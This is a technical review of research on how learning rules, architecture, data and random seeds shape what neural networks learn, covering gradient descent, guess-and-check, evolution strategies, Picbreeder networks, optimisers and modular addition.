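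The researchers trained 80 models on each mixture of sentences and tested them on questions where the rules disagree. With 90% of the sentences favouring the correct rule, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they applied the wrong rule every time. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Greater size made the models more consistent but did not guarantee that they would all learn the same rule.

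The data changed how likely a run was to learn the correct rule. When only 10% of the sentences favoured that rule, some runs still learned it and others scored 0%. Even when all the sentences favoured it, some runs learned the wrong one. Every run with a given mixture used the same learning rule, architecture and data, so the seed determined which rule a model learned. This is strong evidence that the learning rule alone doesn't determine what a network learns, at least when the data allows more than one solution.

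This result is also a small example of what worries Hebbar and Hubinger. They asked whether runs would vary along a spectrum or fall into distinct groups, and these runs fell into groups. The models did equally well on the kind of question they were trained on but behaved in opposite ways on unfamiliar kinds. A developer with only one model and no test sentences that separate the two rules would not know which rule it had learned.

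### Convergence between different kinds of model

Some researchers expect such differences to fade as models improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and good models of either would recover the same underlying world.

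"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that could solve more tasks had more similar internal representations. The paper then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it listed the other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, then made the same kind of list for the caption using the language model. The score was the average overlap between the two lists. Language models that predicted text better had a higher overlap with vision models, although many of the models had seen only one of the two kinds of data.

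Huh and colleagues suggest that each extra task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that work for every task, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one. If this is right, networks converge on similar representations largely because of the breadth of their data and their capacity, and the explanation doesn't depend on a particular formula for the weight updates.

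Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity measurements can make larger networks look more alike by chance. Some similarity scores rise with the number of units in a layer even when two representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times to find the scores that chance alone produced, then rescaled the real score so that chance counted as zero. The correlation between the language model's quality and CKA, a score that compares the similarities between all the items at once, fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For the overlap between lists of ten neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Chance affects this score much less, since two unrelated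 models would share only about 1% of their neighbours in a set of 1,024 pairs. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which things are close together, but not about how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian version, after Plato's student.

Several groups have since disputed how much the models share. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap collapses on larger sets of pictures unless the lists of neighbours grow in proportion, and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You and colleagues, 2026) argues for separating the pattern of relations between items from the distances between them. It reports agreement both among close neighbours and across the whole set, using as evidence for the latter the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins all the items.

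Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute much of this disagreement to some tests being stricter than others. A picture's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a set of a million than in a set of a thousand, so two models must match on finer distinctions to have the same neighbours in the larger set. This explains at least part of the collapse in agreement that Koepke and colleagues reported. In the spanning trees, about 88% of the links that two models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the evidence from neighbours.

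Shi and colleagues also found that when the score is the best match over many layers, the correction for chance can remove a trend present in individual layers. In one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and similarity into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the correlation stayed positive. Gröger and colleagues were right that the uncorrected scores were misleading, but whether models are also converging on the same distances is still an open question.

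Part of the answer may depend on how the networks are trained. Shi and colleagues studied a simple linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and proved that the training procedure determines whether distances match across separate runs. Experiments on that network confirmed the main predictions, but several of those predictions failed in networks that did not meet the proof's assumptions. These results give a reason to expect the training procedure to matter, but they don't yet explain how it matters in a language model.

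*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a more philosophical objection. It accepts that models may share statistical structure, but denies that this is enough to show they represent a single underlying reality. Correlations in the data could produce similar neighbours without determining what the representations are about.

Neighbour overlap is also an average over ordinary pictures and captions. Two of the grammar models could treat mostly the same everyday sentences as alike and still use different rules to turn an unfamiliar sentence into a question. A developer could not work out from a high overlap score which rule either model had learned.

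## Would a network learn the same things without gradient descent?

The grammar runs used different seeds but the same learning rule. To test what the rule contributes, researchers keep the architecture and the data the same but find the weights without gradient descent.

The learning rule could have a large effect on what a network learns, because fitting the training data doesn't determine what the network will do with new examples. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, cite a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave photographs random labels. A standard network fitted those labels perfectly, so it could presumably also have memorised the real labels and learned nothing useful about new photographs. Yet networks trained on real labels usually generalise, meaning they do well on examples they haven't seen.

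Inductive bias is whatever makes training favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Many researchers attribute it to gradient descent, which they think steers training towards solutions that generalise. The volume hypothesis attributes it mainly to the architecture. On this view, most of the weight settings that fit the data also generalise, so almost any method of finding a fit would find one that does.

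### A unit with three weights

Both kinds of bias appear in a single unit that takes three inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. The eight possible inputs can be assigned outputs in 256 ways, but this unit can produce only 14 of them. If one weight is larger than the other two together, ignoring signs, the unit copies or reverses that weight's input. Otherwise it takes a majority vote, possibly with some inputs reversed. If we draw each weight at random between −1 and 1, each of the six copying rules has a probability of 1/12 and each of the eight voting rules 1/16. So the architecture slightly favours the simpler copying rules before any training.

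The simplest alternative to gradient descent is guess-and-check, which draws random weights until one set fits the data. Suppose the right rule is to copy the first input, and the training examples are (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1), both with the answer +1. About 21% of guesses fit both examples. Of those that fit, 40% copy the first input, and the rest use one of two voting rules that each get two of the six unseen inputs wrong. The guesses that fit therefore average 80% accuracy on unseen inputs.

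Gradient descent does better if it starts with all the weights at zero and trains the weighted sum towards +1. The two examples' pushes on w₂ cancel, as do their pushes on w₃, so only w₁ grows. The unit therefore copies the first input and gets every unseen input right. If the weights start at (0, 2, −2), the pushes still cancel, but training ends at (1, 2, −2), which fits both examples but gets two unseen inputs wrong. Gradient descent's advantage here depends on small starting weights.

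### Guess-and-check on pictures

Guess-and-check is practical only for tiny datasets. A function that answered at random would correctly sort 32 pictures into two digits about once in four billion guesses. Chiang and colleagues tried guess-and-check on small image classifiers and found that, among networks with a similar rescaled loss, it produced networks about as accurate on new pictures as gradient descent did. They concluded that generalisation comes mainly from the architecture.

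Peleg and Hein found that the comparison between gradient descent and guess-and-check depended on the starting weights. They trained 2,000 networks with each method on 16 pictures of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, drawn evenly between −1 and 1, gradient descent classified an average of 83.6% of new pictures correctly and guess-and-check 82.8%. With starting weights scaled in the standard way, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same.

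Large starting weights make a network's scores extreme, so once it classifies every training picture correctly, the loss and its slopes are almost zero and gradient descent nearly stops. Guess-and-check doesn't have this problem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't change which digit such a network chooses.

Peleg and Hein also ran gradient descent starting from networks that guess-and-check had found. These networks already fitted the training data, but further training improved almost all of them on new pictures. Widening the networks helped gradient descent but made little difference to guess-and-check, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the learning rule. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and did not improve gradient descent, which they attribute to the architecture. These results are good evidence against the volume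 hypothesis, but only for training sets of up to 32 pictures.

### Counting the networks that fit

Studies with more data had suggested the opposite. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) reported that typical networks that fit the training data were much more accurate on new examples than ordinarily trained ones. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) describe a similar result by Yang and colleagues and suggest that dataset size might explain the disagreement. They tested this with 30, 300 and 600 training examples.

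Pakman and colleagues used binary networks, in which every weight is either +1 or −1, so the number of possible networks is finite. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights, which gives 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possibilities. That is too many to check, so they estimated the number of networks with each combination of training and test accuracy. This count is called the density of states, a term from physics.

The program starts with one network and repeatedly proposes flipping a few of its weights. It keeps an estimate of how common each combination is. It always accepts a move to a rarer combination, but if the new combination seems ten times as common as the current one, it accepts the move only one time in ten. Each visit to a combination raises the estimate for it. Once the program has spent roughly equal time on every combination, it repeats the process, raising the estimates by smaller amounts. The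 longest run took 645 hours.

Among the networks that fit every training example, the counts fall off steeply on both sides of the most common test accuracy. Guess-and-check would therefore almost certainly find a network with about that accuracy. These are the results for the smallest network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which random answers would be right 10% of the time:

| Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent, full dataset | Gradient descent, minibatches |
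|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of full-dataset gradient descent over random sampling fell from 30.2 percentage points to 13.5. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, it fell from 27.1 to 9.1. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the learning rule matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as the dataset grows.

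The trend is less clear than this suggests. With a deeper network on MNIST, the gap fell from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rose to 12.6. The trend also depends on the measure. On MNIST, the smallest network made 1.7 times as many errors with random sampling as with gradient descent at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600, so the relative advantage of gradient descent grew. On Fashion-MNIST, however, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

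Gradient descent did better than random sampling in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and training size. But 600 examples is a small training set, and ordinary networks don't have two-valued weights, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would close at normal scale. Random sampling still reached 75% accuracy on ten digits, so the architecture and the data can account for much of a network's accuracy without gradient descent.

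Pakman and colleagues think the underlying cause is simplicity bias. Many weight settings compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have far more settings than complicated ones. Suppose one random setting in a thousand computes the right function. Guess-and-check then needs at most about a thousand guesses on average, so a wrong function has few chances to fit by luck. A function that is wrong 10% of the time has about a 4% chance of fitting 30 random examples, so guess-and-check will accept some of these functions. The chance of such a function fitting 600 examples is below 10⁻²⁷. This explains why more data helps guess-and-check when the right function is simple for the architecture.

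### Wide networks and deep networks

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that the answer can depend on the shape of the network. They studied matrix factorisation, where a network must recover a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. The network estimates the table by multiplying several weight tables together, sometimes with a non-linear function in between. The hidden table has low rank, meaning a few of its rows determine the rest. A multiplication table, for example, has rank one because every row is a multiple of the first.

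The first theorem covers networks with no non-linear function, or with one that treats positive and negative values symmetrically. As such a network gets wider, guess-and-check gets worse, until it is no better than drawing one random set of weights and ignoring the data. This happens because the entries of the table that a very wide random network produces behave like independent random numbers, so weights that match the measurements are no more likely to get the rest of the table right. For two layers without a non-linear function, an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from small random weights recovers the table, given suitable measurements, so in that case it is provably better than guess-and-check.

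Depth has the opposite effect. If the hidden table has rank one and there is no non-linear function, guess-and-check improves with depth until it is almost always right. The product of many random tables is usually very close to rank one, so a deep network that fits the measurements is probably right. This result depends on the architecture's bias matching the task, and the same bias would presumably hurt if the hidden table had a higher rank. Peleg and Hein found that depth made guess-and-check worse for image classifiers, so the result doesn't carry over directly to them.

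### Starting weights that contain a learning algorithm

So far the starting weights have mostly been random. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) studied what gradient descent can learn when the starting weights are chosen carefully. They proved that, with one example per update, it can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, with almost the same accuracy. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time and the number of examples it uses grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The size of the network and the length of its training are limited in the same way.

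The proof builds a network that works like a computer. Some parts carry out fixed calculations and are designed so that the updates don't disturb them. Other parts act as memory. The network writes information into particular weights by controlling its own output so that the next update changes them. An example that the network already gets right would produce no update, so the construction uses extra random bits in the inputs to stop this from distorting what the network learns.

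The starting weights contain a complete learning algorithm, which uses the updates mainly to write to memory. They don't contain the answer to any particular problem, since the same starting weights work for every learning problem within a given limit on time and number of examples. Ordinary starting weights are independent random numbers with no such organisation.

In the parity task, a learner must tell whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even, without being told which bits count. A wrong choice of bits gives the right answer exactly half the time, so it provides no hint about the right choice. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent averaged over all examples, with a tiny amount of noise, cannot learn parity efficiently, whatever its starting point. Gradient descent can learn it efficiently when it uses one example at a time and a specially constructed starting point,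 because a single example contains details that averaging cancels out. They conjecture that networks with ordinary random starting weights fail to learn functions like this even without noise.

Nobody trains language models from such a starting point, and the theorem is not evidence about what ordinary training will produce. But it does mean that nobody can prove a system lacks an ability just from the fact that it was trained with gradient descent. The proof would also need assumptions about the starting weights, the batch size or the noise.

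### Fine-tuning without backpropagation

For language models, researchers have replaced the usual learning rule mainly in fine-tuning. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies, a family of search methods from the 1970s, to adjust all the weights of models with billions of them. At each step they made 30 copies of the model, added different random noise to each copy's weights and scored the copies on the task. They then updated the original model:

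w ← w + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, and Zᵢ is how far that copy's score was above or below the average, in standard deviations. N is the number of copies and α sets the step size. The weights move towards copies that did well and away from copies that did badly, without backpropagation. The method is still related to gradient descent, because on average the updates follow the gradient of a smoothed version of the score.

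Evolution strategies, which don't use backpropagation, are usually compared with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that does. Qiu and colleagues tested both methods on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 60.5% with evolution strategies and to 32.5% with the better of two GRPO set-ups.

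A difference that large is not typical. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on four tasks using evolution strategies and GRPO. Accuracy on Countdown rose from 20.5% to 78.6% with evolution strategies and to 74.5% with GRPO. On chemistry questions, it rose from 63.4% to 76.5% with evolution strategies and to 74.9% with GRPO. So the model learned similar skills under both rules.

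When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on the four tasks in turn, evolution strategies moved the weights about 90 to 110 times as far as GRPO, and in an almost perpendicular direction. GRPO left about 88% of the weights practically unchanged, compared with 2–4% for evolution strategies. Yet there was no loss barrier between the resulting models, and networks with weights in between were about as accurate as the two models themselves.

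Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. Most directions in weight space hardly affect the score, so GRPO barely moves along them, but evolution strategies add fresh noise in every direction at every step. If d is the number of weights and T the number of updates, the noise should move the weights by about √(α²Td/N). With α = 0.00075, T = 100, N = 30 and about 4 billion weights, the formula gives 87, and the measured distance was 87.3. After 400 updates it gives 173, and the measured distance was 173.0. Almost all of the movement was therefore unrelated to the task.

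Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They reset the smallest weight changes to zero after training, and the model kept most of its improvement until very few changes were left. They also found that GRPO and evolution strategies produced different skills. For Llama 3.2-3B, average accuracy over six tasks with one attempt per problem rose from 44.1% to 47.1% with GRPO and to 45.9% with evolution strategies. But the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 78.6% to 77.0% with GRPO and rose to 80.4% with evolution strategies. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that already succeed, which can make rarer correct solutions harder to reach.

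Researchers disagree about whether the extra movement damages other abilities. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, attribute forgetting to the large, widespread changes. Hoy and colleagues found that accuracy on MMLU fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose slightly with GRPO, but evolution strategies did better on a test of following instructions. Ba and colleagues found that other abilities mostly survived, and suspect that the forgetting reported earlier came from overfitting a small training set. The damage probably depends on the task and the length of training, since Hoy and colleagues saw much more of it with 300 updates per task than with 100.

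### Guessing near a pretrained model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, returned to guess-and-check, but guessed near the weights of a pretrained model. In one test they tried 5,000 random changes to a model's weights. Their method keeps the versions that score best on the training problems, usually 50, and combines their answers to each new problem by vote. For models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies. A larger share of the random changes helped in larger models. Gan and Isola conclude that once pretraining has gone well, the choice of fine-tuning method doesn't matter much.

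The voting makes this hard to interpret. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) left the weights alone and added a random bias to the model's token scores. With the same selection and voting, this did as well as random weight changes or better on most reasoning tasks, so the gains may come from combining varied answers rather than from finding better weights. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tried 300 random changes to each of 18 models, kept the best 20 versions of each, and tested those on new maths problems. On average, only a fifth of the 20 still beat the original model, and for six models none did.

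All these methods also depend on earlier training by gradient descent. Gan and Isola illustrated this with a small network that continues curves. They made 1,000 versions of an untrained network, each with a different random change. The outputs hardly changed, and no version could continue a given straight line. After they pretrained the network on several kinds of curve, random changes of the same size produced many different continuations, and a few followed the line closely.

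## Can two learning rules give the same behaviour and different internal knowledge?

Evolution strategies and GRPO gave Qwen3-4B similar skills but moved its weights in almost perpendicular directions. Most of that movement was random drift, so the difference in direction is poor evidence that the two trained versions contained different knowledge. A better test would compare two networks with the same outputs and examine how each one produces them.

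*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that draw the same picture but differ in their internal knowledge. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The site then made the next 15 by randomly changing the weights of the parents' networks and sometimes adding units and connections, without calculating a gradient.

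One line of breeding led to a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged that network into regular layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a copy new random weights and trained it with gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, and each shows its network's output for every possible input, so the networks agree on all of them, not just on a test set.

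### Drawing every unit

Plotting a hidden unit's activity at each pixel also produces a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists in later ones, and different units correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, none of the 12 layers before the output is symmetric. Its units show irregular patches, many with fine detail that looks nothing like a skull.

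Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth and changing another made an eye wink, while the rest of the picture stayed recognisable as a skull. In the trained network, changing a single weight smeared or broke up the picture.

They call the bred network's representation unified, because the network encodes each regularity once and reuses it, and factored, because independent features have separate controls. They call the other kind fractured and entangled. A fractured network handles one regularity with several unconnected mechanisms, as if a programmer had pasted the same code into many files. In an entangled network, changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent of it.

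Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network contained tidy features spread over combinations of units. They looked for such combinations with a standard statistical method and varied many weights together in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the bred one still changed in meaningful ways.

They suspect that large language models have the same problem, but their evidence for this is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 got such questions right. GPT-3's mistakes may mean that it had separate mechanisms for counting different things, but the skulls show how little outputs reveal about internal mechanisms.

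### Is gradient descent to blame?

The two skull networks differ in more than their learning rule. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, and nobody set out to breed that skull. Symmetry appeared early among its ancestors, long before any looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. The other network was trained by gradient descent to match the finished skull from the first update. Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters a great deal, but say that gradient descent need not always produce fractured representations.

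Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm without human breeders and made particular Picbreeder images the target. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the original networks. This suggests that a fixed target may matter more than whether the updates come from gradients or random changes.

Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced the visitors with AI models that can interpret images. When they varied the weights of one of the resulting skull networks, the picture changed smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, but no weight cleanly opened the mouth or closed an eye. This result falls between those of the two original networks. They tested only one skull, and it was much rougher than the original, so the difference could come from the picture as well as from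 who did the choosing.

Stronger evidence that gradient descent is not to blame comes from Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, who kept gradient descent and changed the loss. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress each hidden unit's activity into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Irregular activity is harder to reconstruct. The main network's loss was

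L = (error on the task) + λ × (reconstruction error)

where λ sets how much regularity counts. A network trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular hidden units than an ordinary one, with almost the same output.

Rewarding regularity would be expected to produce part of that result, so Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. A small transformer trained in the ordinary way fitted its training examples within 1,000 updates but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. With the best version of the extra term, a typical run needed about a twelfth as many updates. This count excludes the computation needed to train the autoencoder, but it shows that the extra term can help the network learn the general rule as well as make its units look neater.

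Some networks may also learn factored representations without a special loss. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains how this could require fewer dimensions. If the world has three independent parts, each with four possible states, a model that represents every combination separately needs 64 dimensions. A model that keeps separate beliefs about each part needs only nine, three for each part, because each part's four probabilities must add up to 1. But Kumar and colleagues ask for more than separate directions for separate facts, since a network could have those and still handle one regularity with several mechanisms.

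### Further training

Two networks with the same outputs can change differently when trained on new data. Suppose both output |x|, the absolute value of x. The first calculates |x| and multiplies it by one weight, k = 1. The second multiplies positive inputs by a = 1 and negative inputs by b = −1. We then train both on positive inputs only, with a target slope of 0.25. The first network now outputs 0.25 for an input of −1, because k applies to negative inputs too, while the second still outputs 1.

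The tangent kernel predicts this difference. K(−1, 1) is 1 for the first network and 0 for the second, so an update at 1 changes the first network's output at −1 as much as its output at 1, but leaves the second network's output at −1 unchanged. Neither reaction is always better, because the first network's is right if the new function is symmetric and wrong if it isn't.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), who also co-wrote the skull paper, used a similar task to study forgetting in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They compared networks trained to output |x| with one they had built by hand to be symmetric. They fine-tuned each network on positive inputs only, moving the slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and then checked whether it still output |x| for negative inputs. The hand-built network forgot little if the slope changed in small enough stages. The trained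 networks forgot much more, even when the stages were smaller. When the new target was a sawtooth, which has nothing in common with |x|, the hand-built network lost its advantage.

The network with separate weights a and b would pass this test perfectly, because updates for positive inputs never change b. So a network can be fractured without forgetting. The trained networks forgot because of entanglement, meaning that updates for positive inputs also made their outputs for negative inputs worse.

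Lehman and Stanley then fine-tuned the skull networks on only the part of the picture around the mouth, to make it open and close 30 times. The bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the trained network's face gradually decayed. When the target was instead a skull with an X painted on one side, both networks forgot a great deal.

The open-mouth pictures came from varying a weight in the bred network, which could have given it an unfair advantage. To check this, Lehman and Stanley had an image-editing model make new targets, including a smaller nose and a different open mouth. The bred network still forgot less on those two, though not every target they tried worked equally well. They also added spare units to the bred networks, and the more they added, the more the networks forgot. This fits their explanation, since gradient descent can use spare units to build features that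 don't follow the original organisation.

### Five rules and no errors

In *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020) separated the effect of the learning rule from those of architecture and data. They trained linear networks with one hidden layer to list the properties of eight living things (two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish). Some properties belonged to all the plants, some only to the trees, and some only to the oak. Each item had its own input unit, so nothing in the input showed that an oak is like a pine.

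Their learning rule has two adjustable numbers. One of them, γ, appears in the update for the output weights:

ΔW₂ = λ × [(y − ŷ)(W₁x)ᵀ + γ(yyᵀ − ŷŷᵀ)W₂]

Here W₁ holds the weights from the input x to the hidden layer, and W₂ holds the weights from the hidden layer to the output ŷ. The correct output is y, and the learning rate is λ. The first term is ordinary gradient descent. The second arises because the output feeds back into the hidden layer with strength γ. Setting γ to 1 gives contrastive Hebbian learning, which compares the network's activity when it produces its own answer with its activity when the output is fixed at the correct answer. Setting γ to −1 gives a rule similar to predictive coding, a theory in which higher brain areas cancel the signals they can predict. The other adjustable number adds Hebb's rule, or its reverse, to the update for W₁.

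When ŷ equals y, both terms are zero, so a network with the right answers stops changing whatever the value of γ. Networks across the tested range of γ learned the task perfectly, but their hidden layers differed. With negative γ, the hidden layer separated plants from animals most strongly. As γ increased, finer distinctions, such as oak versus pine, became more prominent. With a strong Hebbian term, the network learned quickly but its hidden layer no longer reflected the categories.

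These differences affect what a network infers from a new fact. Cao and colleagues added an output unit for a new property, trained only the weights into that unit, and told the network that an oak has the property. If those weights start at zero, the prediction for a pine is

(h_pine · h_oak) / (h_oak · h_oak)

where h is the list of hidden activities for an item and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the first hidden unit responds equally to both trees and the second tells them apart. If the activities are (2, 1) for oak and (2, −1) for pine, the prediction for pine is 3/5 = 0.6. If they are (1, 2) and (1, −2), it is −0.6. The output weights can compensate for this difference on all the old properties, so the two networks can agree about everything they have learned and disagree about the first new question.

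The trained networks differed in their guesses about new properties. With gradient descent, the guesses came to follow the categories, so the network gave a pine a higher chance than a robin of sharing the oak's new property. With γ = 1 and a small anti-Hebbian term, close relatives such as oak and pine had opposing hidden activities during training, and the guesses didn't follow the categories even by the end.

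Cao and colleagues also compared how learning progressed in their networks with how children develop. Children usually learn broad distinctions first, and they can hold false beliefs that nobody taught them, such as that worms have bones. Gradient descent reproduced both patterns, and so did a range of similar rules, but strongly Hebbian rules did not. Comparisons with child development can therefore rule out some theories of how brains learn, but they don't identify a single one. The evidence is also limited to one small dataset and very simple networks.

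### Weights that act together

Engineers rarely train models with brain-inspired rules, so it matters whether more standard rules also produce networks with different internals. Pascanu and colleagues compared gradient descent, AdamW and Shampoo, a rule that takes account of interactions between weights. Under each rule, a network with one hidden layer started from the same weights and learned three versions of the MNIST digits in turn, each with its pixels scrambled differently. The researchers tuned each rule separately and stopped each stage according to its test error, to keep the comparison fair.

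Averaged over ten seeds, the networks trained with Shampoo had the highest final accuracy on the three tasks combined, because they forgot less. Their hidden activity also had a lower effective rank, meaning it varied mainly along fewer directions.

A network with two weights shows why interactions might matter. Suppose the output is w₁ + w₂, both weights are 0 and the target is 1. A rule that considers each weight separately would raise both by 1, so the output would become 2 and the next update would have to undo half the change. AdamW can overshoot in this way too, because it scales each weight's step separately. A rule that accounts for the interaction would raise each weight by 0.5 and reach the target in one update.

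Pascanu and colleagues suggest that repeated overshooting spreads the hidden representation into unnecessary directions. The next task then has less unused room and is more likely to disturb what the network has already learned. This explanation is sensible, but the experiment shows only that less forgetting and lower effective rank occurred together. The researchers describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method.

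In a repeat of the comparison, the networks were trained on pairs of digits, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, even with a lower learning rate. The network trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs, and its internal activity for different digits overlapped less.

Engineers can also design a rule to favour a particular kind of solution. If the rule multiplies each weight's step by a power of the weight's size, weights near zero hardly move and the network learns to rely on a few large ones. An earlier method achieved the same effect by changing the network instead. For example, if we write each weight w as v² and apply gradient descent to v, a small step changes w by its ordinary step multiplied by 4w. We can describe this as a new rule for the old architecture or the old rule for a new one. This equivalence,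 which Pascanu and colleagues accept, means there is no sharp line between the effects of the rule and those of the architecture.

### Rules, examples and noise

Two optimisers may seem to learn different things only because one has made more progress. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared networks at the same training loss, and most of the effect of changing the learning rate disappeared. They also varied how strongly an Adam-like rule rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. This changed which weights received the largest updates, even at equal loss. In an image classifier, it also changed which pictures were hardest for the network to classify.

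In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) asked when the choice of optimiser affects whether a network learns a general rule or only fits its examples. They compared gradient descent with momentum (which accumulates past slopes), Adam and Muon in networks with one hidden layer. In one task, parity, the network had to multiply several noisy plus or minus signs. With up to eight signs, all three optimisers gave at least 97% accuracy on new examples. With thirteen or more, all three were close to guessing, although the inputs still contained enough information for at least 90% accuracy.

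In between, the learning rules gave different results. With eleven signs, accuracy during training was about 79% for all three, but accuracy on new examples was 63% with momentum, 56% with Adam and 52% with Muon, so some networks had learned more of the general rule than others. Muon worked best at the lowest learning rate tested, so an even lower one might have improved its result.

In another task, Muon did much better than Adam and momentum on the rarest kind of example. Each answer depended on one of three pairs of signs, which applied in 60%, 30% and 10% of cases. The input also contained a misleading clue and thousands of irrelevant numbers. On the 10% group, Muon scored 67.6%, compared with 56.0% for Adam and 55.6% for momentum.

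Zhang and Liu then froze the weights from the background noise at their random starting values. The noise still reached the hidden units, but the network could no longer learn how to weight it. Accuracy on the rarest kind rose to 84.4% with Muon, 88.6% with Adam and 84.9% with momentum, so Muon no longer led. On a harder task, which also had thousands of irrelevant inputs, all 20 optimiser set-ups scored about 50% on the most difficult examples. Freezing the weights from the irrelevant inputs raised accuracy with the three main rules to between 68% and 71%, a far larger effect than changing the optimiser.

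These are small artificial tasks, each run with three seeds, but a similar difference may exist in language models. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) finds that Muon's advantage over Adam is in the rare associations that models store for next-token prediction. Two models with similar average losses could therefore differ in which uncommon facts they know. Zhang and Liu's freezing experiment is a reason not to assume this advantage is the same for every dataset or architecture.

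### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is the best-known task on which networks give the same answers by different methods. It works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. Researchers found that small transformers trained on this task represent each number as a point on a circle.

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. The method called the clock adds the two angles to get 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. Networks represent angles by their sines and cosines, so they have to multiply these to add the angles.

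*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) identified another method that needs no such multiplication. It averages the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza. For 10 and 5, the average is at 225 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling its angle gives 450 degrees, so the answer is again 3.

The two methods differ in their scores for each possible answer c. As *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out, for numbers a and b these are:

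clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

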